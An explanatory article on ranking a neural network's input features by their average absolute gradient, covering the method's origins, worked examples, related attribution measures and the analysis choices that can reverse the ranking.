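# Ranking Input Features by Their Average Absolute Gradient, and How Far to Trust the Ranking

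## What is the average absolute gradient, and what does it rank?

The average absolute gradient measures how steeply, on average, the output of a trained machine-learning model rises or falls as one of its inputs changes. An analyst computes it for every input, or feature, and sorts the features by it to rank them for the whole model. The model is usually a neural network with thousands or millions of internal weights that nobody can interpret one by one. The ranking reduces these to an ordered list of named features.

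The list ranks features by sensitivity, which is how fast the output changes when a feature changes very slightly. People often read it as a ranking by importance, which is a stronger claim and sometimes false. Engineers in the early 1990s called the score saliency, and recent papers call it average sensitivity or, with a small modification, a mean attribution score.

### Definition

Here we treat a trained model as a fixed function f that takes a list of d numbers, one per feature, and returns one number. A feature might be a company's recent stock return, the voltage at an electrode or a person's genotype at one position in the DNA. If a model returns several numbers, such as a probability for each of ten classes, the analyst picks one to study.

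The per-sample gradient of feature j is the partial derivative ∂f(x_i)/∂x_j. It is the slope of the output in the direction of feature j at sample x_i, with all other features fixed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, describe gradients as a local approximation of a feature's coefficients. Close to any one sample a smooth model is nearly linear, and the gradients are the coefficients of that linear model. In an ordinary linear regression they are the same everywhere. In a neural network they differ from sample to sample, so a ranking for the whole model needs a way of combining them. The average absolute gradient drops the signs and takes the mean over N samples:

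S_j = (1/N) Σ_i |∂f(x_i)/∂x_j|

The reason the slopes differ is visible in the smallest useful network, which has one hidden layer of sigmoid units (units whose output follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1). Steppe (1994), in *Feature and Model Selection in Feedforward Neural Networks*, derives the gradient for this case. In slightly simplified notation it is

∂z/∂x_j = z(1 − z) Σ_h v_h · y_h(1 − y_h) · w_jh

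where z is the network's output, y_h the output of hidden unit h, w_jh the weight from feature j to that unit, and v_h the weight from the unit to the output. The weights are the same for every sample. The factors y_h(1 − y_h) are not: each reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the unit sits halfway up its curve, and falls towards zero when the unit is nearly off or nearly fully on. A large weight can therefore count for a great deal at one sample and for almost nothing at the next.

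### Calculation and cost

The calculation has five steps.

1. Forward pass: run one sample through the model and keep the intermediate values.
2. Backward pass: apply the chain rule from the chosen output back through each layer to the inputs, leaving the weights as they are. This yields d per-sample gradients at once.
3. Take the absolute value of each.
4. Repeat for all N samples and average the results, feature by feature.
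5. Sort the d averages, largest first.

The backward pass is the same procedure used to train a neural network. During training, it computes derivatives of the model's error with respect to the weights. Here it computes derivatives of the model's output with respect to the inputs. Standard neural-network software does this without any change to the model.

The method's main practical attraction is that it needs only one backward pass per sample, however many features there are. *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits* (Yelmen, Alver and colleagues, 2026) uses 290,522 genetic variants per person. Changing each variant separately and measuring the effect on the output would take 290,522 extra forward passes per person, instead of one backward pass. A model with several outputs needs one backward pass for each output of interest.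 Computation time still grows with the size of the network and the dataset, as *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2022) points out. It is also longer than for older methods that calculate importance directly from the weights, which are faster because they ignore the features' values.

The model has to be differentiable. A decision tree's output changes only in steps, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere and the score can't usefully rank its features.

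### A worked example

For example, a model might compute f = 2a + b² − 0.5c from three features, with four samples in which b equals −2, −1, 1 and 2. The slope is 2 with respect to a, 2b with respect to b, and −0.5 with respect to c, so the values of a and c don't affect the average absolute gradients.

| Feature | Per-sample gradients | Signed average | Average absolute gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
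| a | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| b | −4, −2, 2, 4 | 0 | 3 |
| c | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The ranking is b, a, c. A signed average would give b a score of zero and make it look as if the model ignores it, although its slope is at least as steep as that of a at all four samples. Steppe gives this cancelling of positive and negative derivatives as the reason for taking absolute values. Gradients of both signs also occur in ordinary problems. For example, electricity demand falls as a cold day gets milder and rises as a warm day gets hotter, so a good model of demand would have temperature gradients of both signs.

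The score omits the direction of the effect. If the model contained −2a in place of 2a, the score of a would still be 2. You can't tell from c's score of 0.5 that c lowers the output, or from b's score of 3 that b lowers it on one side of zero and raises it on the other. *NeuralSens*, an R package, reports the signed mean and the standard deviation of the gradients alongside a squared version of the score. For the model above, a has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0, which indicates a linear effect, while b has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 3.2. The mean and standard deviation restore most of the information that the absolute value removes, with little extra computation. A cruder check is to compare the score with the absolute value of the mean gradient. If they are equal, the gradient never changed sign in the data.

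Averaging also hides how the gradient varies across samples. A feature with a gradient of 12 at one sample and 0 at the other three would score 3, the same as b, though the squared and maximum versions of the score would rank it above b.

### Origin

Dennis Ruck, Steven Rogers and Matthew Kabrisky proposed the ranking in 1990 for choosing the inputs of multilayer perceptrons, then the standard type of neural network. Ruck was working on automatically detecting targets in sensor data, which had many candidate features, and it was unclear which ones a network needed.

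Steppe recounts that one would ideally measure the derivatives over the whole space of possible inputs. With R points along each of M features, that takes R^M evaluations, or ten billion for ten points and ten features. Ruck instead started from each training sample and moved one feature at a time through R evenly spaced values across its range, leaving the others at the sample's own values. A feature's score was the sum of its absolute derivatives over all these points and all the network's outputs. For P training samples, this required a feasible P × R × M points. Ruck (1990), in *Characterization of Multilayer Perceptrons and Their Application to Multisensor Automatic Target Detection*, reported that the resulting order resembled that of a conventional statistical method, and that the network effectively ignored useless inputs.

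The present form of the score comes from a study of a nuclear power plant. Guo and Uhrig (1992), in *Sensitivity analysis and applications to nuclear power plant*, used weekly records of about 40 variables from the two units of the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee to find out what made its heat rate drift. The heat rate is the amount of heat a plant uses for each unit of electricity, so when it rises, the plant produces less electricity from the same heat. Their companion article, *Use of Artificial Neural Networks to Analyze Nuclear Power Plant Performance* (1992), describes how they grouped the records into clusters, trained a network on the cluster centres and reproduced the heat rate with an error below 0.1 percent. They then took the partial derivative of the heat rate with respect to each input.

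According to Steppe, Guo and Uhrig averaged the absolute derivatives over the known samples, for one output at a time. Ruck's sum had pooled all the outputs and included artificial points, many of which combined values in ways that no real sample did. Ruck wanted to find inputs that a network could do without, whereas Guo and Uhrig wanted to tell plant staff where to intervene. Guo and Uhrig also trained another network to predict the most sensitive input from the remaining ones, and ranked those inputs in turn.

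Steppe later compared several ways of choosing the points and judged the known samples "probably the best choice", because they lie where there are data and require R × M times fewer evaluations than Ruck's scheme. The supporting experiment used three small classification problems, each with one informative feature and one feature of pure noise. The informative feature scored 9.0, 16.2 and 14.1 times as high as the noise when the average was taken over the known samples, and 9.0, 17.9 and 15.5 times as high when it was taken over the entire input space.

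That agreement is weak evidence because the networks behind these figures had a single hidden unit. With only one hidden unit, the gradient formula above makes the ratio between two features' gradients the same at every point. Steppe's finding that the two versions also stayed close in networks with more hidden units is stronger evidence, though it comes from problems with only two features.

### Present uses

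In genetics, Yelmen and colleagues trained networks to tell 1,814 people with schizophrenia or a related diagnosis from 7,325 controls in the Estonian Biobank. They took the absolute gradient of the output for every variant in every patient, rescaled each patient's gradients to sum to one, and averaged them over the patients. They did this for ten networks that differed only in their random starting point. Under their stricter rule, a variant had to score in the top 0.01 percent, which left 29 of the 290,522. The ranking thus gives a short list of places in the genome for further study with other methods. They also tested it against two alternatives on simulated traits.

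In finance, Wang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *NewsNet-SDF*, built a network to estimate the stochastic discount factor, which links future payoffs to today's prices. Its inputs include 56 characteristics of each firm, economic time series and a numerical summary of newspaper articles. They computed S_j exactly as defined above and plotted the top 50 features. Accruals, which reflect the gap between a firm's reported earnings and its cash flow, came first, followed by momentum, research spending relative to sales and several components of the news text. They treat the high ranks of the news components as validation of their decision to include text. Another of their experiments is better evidence for that decision, because the model's Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) fell from 2.80 to 1.65 when they removed the news altogether.

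*EEG-to-Gait Decoding via Phase-Aware Representation Learning* (2025) applies a closely related score to brain signals. Its network predicts the angles of six leg joints during walking from two-second recordings at 64 scalp electrodes. Each electrode has a gradient at each of 400 time points. Averaging over time, and then over the test subjects, gives one value per electrode, and these values form a map of the scalp. The highest values are near the crown of the head, at electrodes such as Cz, C1 and C2, above the brain areas that control the legs.

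### Sensitivity, influence and importance in the world

All three papers use the score to say which features matter, but "matter" can mean three things. Sensitivity, which the score measures, is how much the output changes when a feature changes very slightly. Influence is how much the output changes when a feature varies over the values it actually takes. Importance in the world is how much the real outcome would change if somebody changed the thing that the feature measures.

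Suppose that the model f = 2a + b² − 0.5c predicts the heat rate of a power plant. Here a is a pressure gauge reading that stays within a band 0.1 wide, b is another measurement with the four values given earlier, and c is the plant's load as a percentage of its maximum, which varies by 20 points over the year. The average absolute gradient ranks them b, a, c, with scores of 3, 2 and 0.5. Over the real range of the data, however, a can change the prediction by only 0.2, while b changes it by 3, since b² ranges from 1 to 4, and c changes it by 10. Ranking the features by these changes gives c, b, a.

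Now suppose an engineer recalibrates the gauge so that it reads 0.05 higher. The prediction rises by 0.1, but the plant uses exactly as much heat as before because the actual pressure has not changed. The gradient for load is −0.5 whether the model has learned that running the plant harder lowers the heat rate or that load and heat rate both vary with the season. Guo and Uhrig aimed to tell staff where to intervene, which requires knowing how changing an input would affect the plant. A derivative of the network cannot show this, however accurate the network is.

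Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that most methods for dividing a single prediction among its features, including all those that use gradients, measure association. The results of these methods are causal only under assumptions that authors rarely state and the data satisfy even more rarely. The electrode-map paper moves from association to cause when it takes the steep gradients near the crown as suggesting that those electrodes have a critical role in the brain's processing of gait. The gradients show only that the network's output is sensitive to those channels. The channels' position over the leg area makes the claim plausible, but that is anatomical evidence. A recording disturbance in time with the steps could also produce steep gradients. A network has gradients even when it predicts poorly, and on one of the paper's two datasets this one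 explained less than 5 percent of the variance in the joint angles.

### Three other measures

Permutation importance is the accuracy a model loses when an analyst shuffles one feature's values among the samples. It is useful for finding out how much the model's accuracy depends on that feature. Unlike the gradient, it requires the true answers, and it covers the feature's actual range because the shuffled values are real. Yelmen and colleagues measured the change in the output instead of the loss of accuracy, because a single genetic variant among hundreds of thousands hardly affects accuracy.

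Shapley attribution shows how much of one prediction is due to each feature. It averages each feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. In the model above, the order doesn't matter because the three terms are added together. If the model were the product ab, with both features going from 0 to 1, the feature added second would get all the credit, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature one half.

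The user must first decide whether to replace absent features with reference values or with values that are likely given the features already present. Sarpong and Commey note that the two choices generally agree only if the features are independent. To rank features across the whole model, analysts average the absolute attributions over the samples. These averages are in the units of the prediction, so *Quantifying USA tariffs effect* (2025) cautions against comparing them between stock markets whose indices stand at different levels. It also adds a permutation measure to the Shapley ranking.

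Integrated gradients compare a sample with a baseline, a reference input chosen by the user. A feature's attribution is its difference from the baseline multiplied by the average gradient along the straight path from baseline to sample. *Opening the Black Box* (2025) applies this definition to forecasts of Singapore's economic growth. The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the output at the baseline, so the method is suited to explaining that difference.

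For b = 1 and a baseline of zero, the gradient at the sample is 2, but the average gradient along the path is 1, so the attribution is 1, exactly what b² contributes. The pressure gauge's reading is always within 0.1 of any baseline in its band, so its attribution would be at most 0.2 despite its steep slope. Attributions depend heavily on the baseline. Yelmen and colleagues tried several and settled on a vector of zeros, which in their coding stands for a person with two different versions of the DNA at every position, though no such person exists. They chose it because it gave more true signals and fewer false ones in preliminary runs.

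## Which choices in the calculation can reverse the order?

The average absolute gradient needs no baseline, whereas integrated gradients depend heavily on which baseline is chosen. The analyst still has to choose the units of the features, the averaging rule, the model output, the samples, and what counts as the same feature from one sample to the next. Each of these choices can reverse the order of two features without changing the network's predictions. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that anyone who reports a ranking should report the assumptions with it.

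### Units and scaling

A gradient is the change in output per unit of a feature, so its size depends on the unit. If a network that scores loan applicants has a slope of 0.01 per year of age and 0.00002 per dollar of income, age ranks first. If the lender instead records income in thousands of dollars, the slope for income becomes 0.02 and income ranks first, although every applicant's score is unchanged. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, therefore recommend putting features on comparable scales before building the model.

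Adding a constant to a feature does not change the ranking, because the gradient stays the same, as it does when a temperature is converted from degrees Celsius to kelvins. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) illustrates this with two networks for handwritten digits, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their gradient maps were identical, but multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value gave different maps for the two networks.

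The usual way to remove the effect of units is to multiply each feature's score by the feature's standard deviation. By the chain rule, this gives the average absolute gradient with respect to the standardised feature, which is the feature shifted to mean 0 and scaled to standard deviation 1. If the standard deviation is 30,000 dollars for income and 15 years for age, the scaled scores are 0.6 and 0.15, and income ranks first whichever currency it is measured in.

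Scaling also brings the score closer to a feature's influence on the prediction, but the two can still differ. In the power-plant model f = 2a + b² − 0.5c, the pressure gauge a stays within a band 0.1 wide. Its standard deviation is at most 0.05, so its scaled score is at most 0.1, and it drops from second place to last. If the load c is spread evenly over its 20 points, it scores 2.9. But b scores 4.7 and still ranks first, although c moves the prediction by 10 and b by only 3. The score for b is high because its slope is steep on both sides of zero, but the slope changes sign, so moving b from −2 to 2 leaves the prediction unchanged.

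The standard deviation is also a poor summary of a skewed feature. If one applicant in a hundred earns 3 million dollars more than the average of the rest, the standard deviation of income rises from 30,000 to about 300,000 dollars. Income's scaled score then rises from 0.6 to 6, which ranks it above a feature that scores 2, although the slope and the other 99 applicants' incomes have not changed. Taking the logarithm of income reduces the skew, but it also multiplies each applicant's gradient by that applicant's income, which can change the order again.

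For a feature that is either 0 or 1, the standard deviation depends only on how common the 1s are: it is 0.5 if half the samples have a 1, and about 0.1 if one in a hundred does. After scaling by the standard deviation, a rare flag with a slope of 3 scores 0.3 and ranks below a common flag with a slope of 1, which scores 0.5. If the analyst instead scales every feature to run from 0 to 1, both flags keep their slopes and the rare one ranks first. Steppe lists both kinds of scaling as typical for neural networks, so two routine preparations of the same data can give opposite orders. The rare flag has a larger effect on the people who have it, but the common flag accounts for more of the variation across the population.

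Gradients can also mislead for flags, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change and a flag can only switch between 0 and 1. If the output follows a steep S-shaped curve between those values, it can rise from almost 0 to almost 1 while the slope at both ends stays below 0.001. Horel, Mison and colleagues (2018) argue in *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* that gradient scores still suit categories, since a network handles their numerical codes as continuous values. That makes the gradient computable, but not necessarily informative. When there are only a few binary features, it is safer to switch each one and record the change in output, which takes one extra forward pass per feature and sample.

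### Mean, squared and maximum versions

Suppose all features have comparable scales. Feature A has a gradient of 1 at every sample, and feature B has a gradient of 6 at a tenth of the samples and 0 at the rest. The mean absolute value ranks A first, 1 to 0.6. The root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared gradient, ranks B first, 1.90 to 1. The maximum also ranks B first, 6 to 1.

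Horel and colleagues use the squared version:

λ_j = (100/C) · √[ (1/n) Σ_i (∂f(x_i)/∂x_j)² ]

The constant C makes the scores of all features add up to 100. Squaring the gradients keeps positive and negative values from cancelling, as taking the absolute value also does. The formula's test used 10,000 observations from the equation Y = cos(X1) + sin(X2) + 2·X3 + X4 + X5/100 plus a little noise, with all inputs drawn from the same normal distribution. As expected, X3 scored about twice as much as X4, X1 and X2 scored about the same, and X5 scored almost nothing. This test can't separate the versions either, because both rank the features in the same order when applied to the equation itself. For X1 to X5, the root mean square gives 0.66, 0.75, 2, 1 and 0.01, and the mean absolute value gives 0.58, 0.69, 2, 1 and 0.01.

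All three versions belong to one family. Pizarroso and colleagues define the α-mean of a feature's N gradients g_i as

M_α = [ (1/N) Σ_i |g_i|^α ]^(1/α)

An α of 1 gives the mean absolute value, and an α of 2 gives the root mean square. As α grows, the result approaches the maximum absolute value. The order of A and B above reverses at an α of about 1.29.

They also prove that each member of the family is proportional to the largest total change in output that small nudges to one feature can cause, with the sizes of the changes added up over all samples. The members differ in the limit placed on the nudges. For the mean absolute gradient, the same limit applies to every nudge. For the root mean square, only the sum of the squared nudges is limited, so the total is largest when the nudges are bigger where the slope is steeper. For the maximum gradient, the sum of the nudges is limited, so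 the total is largest when only the steepest sample is nudged. The mean absolute version therefore suits a question about equal small changes to every sample. The squared version has the advantage of a mathematical link to the total effect index, the share of the output's variance that involves a given feature.

High values of α can reveal a feature that matters only in a small region. The same paper gives the example Y = X1² + 2·X2 + 0.1·∛X3, with 50,000 samples from normal distributions. The root mean square makes X3 look almost irrelevant, but the curve for X3 rises quickly once α exceeds 4, and its maximum is far above that of X2. The paper interprets this as evidence that changes in X3 near zero cause large changes in the output.

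The slope there is very steep, but it produces only small changes in Y. The slope of the cube-root term exceeds 2, the slope of X2, only when X3 is within about 0.002 of zero, as it is in fewer than 0.2 percent of the samples. Crossing that whole region changes Y by less than 0.03. The maximum is correct as a measure of sensitivity, but badly misleading as a measure of influence.

Their example with real data is a network that predicts house prices in Californian districts from eight standardised features. Latitude has a lower root mean square gradient than longitude, but in some places the price is more sensitive to latitude than to any other feature. They suggest that these could be places where a short move north or south leads to a much more expensive block. They advise looking at the whole curve before deleting any features, because a ranking by root mean square would miss such cases.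 The maximum has the drawback of depending on a single sample.

*xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a recent model for tabular data, uses the squared version. It builds predictors from kernel machines, which compare a new sample with the training samples. After fitting, it computes the average gradient outer product, a matrix whose entry for features j and k is the average of g_j · g_k over the samples. The diagonal entries are mean squared gradients, so they rank features in the same order as the root mean square. The off-diagonal entries show whether the output tends to respond to two features in the same direction or in opposite directions, which no single-feature score can show.

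Another option is to rescale each sample's gradients before averaging. Yelmen and colleagues did this for each patient in their genetic study, and *AGOP-IxG* (2026) likewise builds its dataset-wide ranking from normalised vectors. The three samples below show the effect.

| Sample | Gradient of A | Gradient of B | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
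| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Average | 3.40 | 1.87 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Without rescaling, sample 1 determines the ranking because all its gradients are large. With rescaling, every sample has the same weight, including samples where the output barely changes with any feature.

### Class score, probability or loss

A classifier offers several outputs to differentiate. Its last layer produces a score z_k for each class, also called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

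p_c = e^(z_c) / Σ_k e^(z_k)

During training, the loss is usually −log p_c, where c is the correct class. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive how the gradients of these quantities are related. Their result for the probability can be written as

∂p_c/∂x_j = p_c Σ_(k≠c) p_k (∂z_c/∂x_j − ∂z_k/∂x_j)

With two classes, the gradient of a class's probability p is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two score gradients. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the network is undecided and 0.0099 when it is 99 percent sure, so one undecided sample counts as much in the average as about 25 confident ones with the same score gradients. For the gradient of the loss, the factor is 1 − p in absolute value, where p is now the probability of the correct class. At 99 percent confidence, this factor is 0.01 for a correct prediction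 and 0.99 for a mistake. It is 0.5 when the network is undecided.

These weights can produce three different rankings from one network. In the table below, the predictions are confident and correct for a third of the samples (p = 0.99), undecided for a third (p = 0.5) and confidently wrong for a third (p = 0.01). The first three columns of numbers give the slope of the score difference in favour of the correct class.

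| Feature | p = 0.99 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 | Average, score difference | Average, probability | Average, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.67 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

The score difference ranks the features A, B, C. The probability ranks them B, A, C because it mostly reflects undecided cases, and the loss ranks them C, B, A because it gives most weight to mistakes. Useful classifiers are rarely confidently wrong a third of the time, but even a few mislabelled samples can account for much of a loss-based average when the network fits the rest well.

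Some researchers avoid the vanishing factors by differentiating the class score itself. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying data with missing parts, uses the predicted class's score because a loss-based measure can underestimate the importance of informative inputs when the network is confident.

The class score has a different defect, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, set out in a few lines. Add the same function g(x) to every class score. Each term in the softmax then gains the factor e^(g(x)), which cancels:

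e^(z_c + g) / Σ_k e^(z_k + g) = e^g · e^(z_c) / (e^g · Σ_k e^(z_k)) = p_c

Adding the same function g to every class score z_c leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged at every input, so the loss and the gradients of the probabilities and the loss don't change either. But the gradient of each class score changes from ∇z_c to ∇z_c + ∇g, and g can be any differentiable function.

For instance, let z_1 = 2a + b and z_2 = 0. The gradient of z_1 ranks a above b, by 2 to 1. Adding g = 3b to both scores gives z_1 = 2a + 4b and z_2 = 3b, which ranks b above a, by 4 to 2. The difference z_1 − z_2 is still 2a + b, so the two networks make identical predictions. Lerma and Lucas describe an extreme case in which a feature raises all class scores equally. The feature has no effect on any probability, but its class-score gradient can be arbitrarily large. They also point out that two equally good training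 runs could end with different rankings, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities.

A deliberate attack is also possible. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) reports an alteration of this kind to the image classifier VGG19. The alteration strongly distorted the heatmaps computed from class scores but did not change those computed from probabilities.

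Class-score gradients usually look sensible in ordinary networks, and Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because the scores also act as a rough model of what each class's inputs look like. In image experiments, training a network to improve this implicit model made its gradients more structured and explanatory, and worsening the model made them less so. If they are right, a feature can rank high because it is typical of a class, even if it doesn't help to tell that class from the others. Using the probability avoids this because it compares classes. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the corresponding result for Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to highlight regions of an image. The map for a probability is a weighted sum of differences between the maps for the class scores, and subtracting another class's map removes regions that belong to that class.

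The choice of output makes a considerable difference. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the performance of gradient-based methods varied significantly depending on whether they were applied to class scores or probabilities. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, lists the choice between class score, probability and loss among those that determine what an attribution means. In experiments with 120 questions put to a language model, changing such choices substantially changed the ranking of tokens (words and word fragments).

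Nguyen used integrated gradients. With plain gradients, a probability p and its logarithm rank the features in the same order for any single sample, because the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. The two rankings can differ only after averaging over samples.

Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but say that methods prone to vanishing gradients, which include the average absolute gradient, may do better with class scores. The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), is a good compromise. It depends only on the probabilities, so adding g to every score does not change it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) shows that the loss gradient equals the log-odds gradient multiplied by 1 − p (up to sign), so using the log-odds removes the factor that makes the gradients of confident samples small. That paper deals with gradients with respect to a network's weights,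 but the factor comes from the softmax and is the same for gradients with respect to inputs. With two classes, the log-odds is the score difference in the table above. The probability remains the better choice if the question is which features could change the outcome of undecided cases.

For models with several outputs, the ranking can also depend on whether one combines the outputs, as Ruck did, or takes them one at a time, as Guo and Uhrig did. If feature A has slopes of 2, 0 and 0 for three outputs and feature B has slopes of 1, 1 and 1, A ranks first for the first output, but B ranks first for the sum.

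### Which samples to average over

The gradients of a nonlinear model depend on where the analyst evaluates them. Suppose that in the model f = a + b², b is 0.1 or −0.1 in nine samples out of ten, and 3 or −3 in the tenth. The average absolute gradient over the samples is 0.78 for b and 1 for a, so a ranks first. Over a fine, even grid from −3 to 3, the average for b rises to 3 and b ranks first, because the grid gives equal weight to values of b that don't occur in the data.

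Steppe compared a grid, random points and the known samples as the points at which to average the gradient. The scores differed markedly, but the ratios between features, which determine the ranking, hardly changed. A classifier's output changes fastest at the border between classes, so a method that puts many points near the border gives every feature a larger score. When the classes are far apart, few real samples lie near the border, so the known samples give the smallest scores.

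The comparison in the previous section used problems with only two features. Steppe also tried a harder problem, distinguishing tanks, trucks and armoured personnel carriers from other objects in sensor images, with nine features such as an object's length-to-width ratio and its contrast with the background. In 30 networks with four hidden units each, the top feature scored on average 4.54 times as high as the bottom one on the grid, 4.56 times at random points and 4.53 times on the known samples. With four hidden units these ratios could have differed, so their agreement is a real finding. But it comes from one dataset, and we can infer little from the ratio between the top and bottom features about features with close scores in the middle of the list.

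Whether to average over training or test samples depends on what the ranking is for. Horel and colleagues use the training samples to describe what the model has learned. Test samples are closer to the data the model will be used on, and they need no labels if the gradients are of class scores or probabilities. The choice matters most for gradients of probabilities and losses. A network that has nearly memorised its training data predicts the correct class with probability close to 1 on most of it. These gradients are then close to zero on most training samples, so the few samples with less certain predictions dominate the average.

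Restricting the average to one class can also reverse the order. Suppose that 10 percent of the people in a medical dataset are ill. Marker A has a gradient of 1 for everyone, and marker B has a gradient of 4 for the ill and 0.5 for the healthy. Over the whole dataset, B averages 0.85 and ranks below A, but among the ill it averages 4 and ranks above A. Yelmen and colleagues averaged over patients only, which fits their interest in the disease. *VG-TIE* (2026), which turns rows of a table into images for a classifier, reports the average over all samples, the average for each class, and the difference between classes.

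Averaging can also hide differences between groups that are not classes. Beaglehole and colleagues constructed data in which the outcome depends on x1, x3 and x5 when x0 is positive, and on x9, x11 and x13 otherwise. An average over all samples lists all seven features as relevant but does not show that, besides x0, at most three of them matter for any one sample. Their method first splits the data, then computes a separate ranking for each part. In New York taxi records, pickup location was important for predicting tips in one part of the data and less important in another.

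### Whether a feature is the same in every sample

Averaging gradients by position makes sense only if position j has the same meaning in every sample. This is true of a table where column 3 is always age, but not of photographs, where pixel 3 may show an ear in one and grass in the next.

Averaging gradients pixel by pixel can reverse the order when a feature moves between pictures. In a set of animal photographs, for example, the animal's eye might appear at ten different places, each in a tenth of the pictures. If a classifier's gradient is 1 at the eye and 0.2 at a date stamp that is always in the same corner, the eye scores five times as high as the stamp in every picture. After averaging, however, each of the ten eye positions scores 0.1, and the stamp comes first with 0.2. *VG-TIE* avoids the problem by assigning each feature of the table to a fixed pixel, so that heatmaps from different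 samples line up. Scalp electrodes also line up, as long as everyone wears them in the same places.

Time series can be aligned by counting back from the moment of the prediction. To score each time lag, Horel and colleagues take the root mean square gradient of each feature at that lag and average these values over the features. The scores rank lags, such as yesterday and last week, rather than features.

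Text has the same problem as photographs, since the word "not" may be third in one sentence and ninth in another. A word also has no numerical value to change slightly. A language model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of perhaps thousands of numbers, so the gradient with respect to a token is also a list. *GrAInS* (2025) describes this form of the gradient as a measure of a token's saliency. To rank tokens, the analyst has to reduce each list to one number.

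The method used to reduce each token's gradient vector to a single number can also reverse the order. Let token A have the gradient (3, 0, 0) and token B the gradient (2, 2, −2). The sum of absolute values puts B first by 6 to 3, while the largest absolute value puts A first by 3 to 2. *GAUGE* multiplies gradients by a signed term and then sums absolute values, so that components of opposite sign don't cancel. Wang and colleagues describe an early method that takes the largest absolute gradient across a pixel's red, green and blue values. Once each token has a single number, the analyst can rank words instead of positions by averaging over all occurrences of each word, although a word such as "bank" may play different roles in different sentences.

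Another approach drops the ranking of words and works with the coordinates of the internal vectors, which do stay the same from one text to the next. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) computes the average gradient outer product of a predictor trained on such vectors. It then uses the matrix's top eigenvectors, the directions in which the average squared slope is greatest, to represent concepts. Directions are more useful than single coordinates because a concept can be spread over many coordinates. A slope of 1 along each of two coordinates is the same as a slope of 1.41 along the diagonal between them and 0 across it, so a ranking of coordinates depends on the choice of axes.

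For text generators, the ranking also depends on whether it includes the tokens the model has already generated, since each one becomes an input for the next. In Nguyen's experiments, the model's own earlier output received 29 percent of the total attribution for the next token, and the user's question received 25 percent. Leaving out the generated tokens would move the question's tokens up the ranking. Nguyen recommends leaving them out to find which parts of the prompt shaped the answer, and including them to explain the prediction of the next token.

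## What does a feature's average gradient prove about its total effect?

Even after an analyst has chosen the units, the samples and the output, the average absolute gradient measures sensitivity, whereas most users want to know about influence. Engineers who work with large simulations have the same problem, which they study in a field called global sensitivity analysis. They may want to know, for example, which of a flood model's many uncertain inputs cause most of the uncertainty in the predicted water level. A low average gradient proves that a feature has a small effect if the features are independent and their distributions meet some conditions, but a high average doesn't prove that the effect is large.

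### Elementary effects

Sensitivity analysts reached the average absolute gradient by their own route. In 1991 the statistician Max Morris proposed a cheap way to find the unimportant inputs of a slow simulation. Morris scaled every input to run from 0 to 1 and laid a grid over the range. The elementary effect of input j is the change in output when that input moves by a fixed step Δ, divided by the step:

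EE_j(x) = [f(x_1, …, x_j + Δ, …, x_d) − f(x)] / Δ

The analyst computes each input's elementary effect, the change in output divided by the step in that input, at R random grid points, which takes R(d + 1) runs of the model for d inputs. A high mean indicates a strong overall effect, and a high standard deviation indicates a nonlinear effect or an interaction with other inputs. Because effects of opposite sign can cancel in the mean, Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli proposed in 2007 to average the absolute values instead, a measure they called μ*. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) points out that μ* becomes the average absolute gradient as the step shrinks to zero.

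Morris's step is comparable in size to the input's whole range. Kucherenko and Iooss consider this a drawback because the method can't correctly capture effects on a scale much smaller than the step. But it can be an advantage when ranking features by influence, as the sine example below shows.

### The total effect index

The total effect index is a standard measure of influence in this field. To compute it, take a random sample, redraw the value of feature j at random, and keep the other features as they are. Half the average squared change in output is the variance that involves feature j:

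D_j = ½ E[(f(x) − f(x with x_j redrawn))²]

The index T_j is D_j divided by the total variance of the output. D_j also equals the variance of the output when only feature j varies, averaged over the values of the other features.

If the features are independent, the output can be written in exactly one way as a sum of a constant, a term for each feature, a term for each pair, and so on, with the variances of the terms adding up to the total variance. D_j is the sum of the variances of all terms that contain feature j, so an interaction counts once for each feature in it, and the indices can add up to more than 1. For the product xy, with both features spread evenly from −1 to 1, each index is 1.

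In the power-plant model f = 2a + b² − 0.5c, let all three features be independent, with a and c uniformly distributed over ranges of width 0.1 and 20. The terms containing a, b and c have variances of 0.003, 2.25 and 8.33, so the features' total effect indices are 0.0003, 0.21 and 0.79. The total effect index ranks the features c, b, a, while the average absolute gradient ranks them b, a, c.

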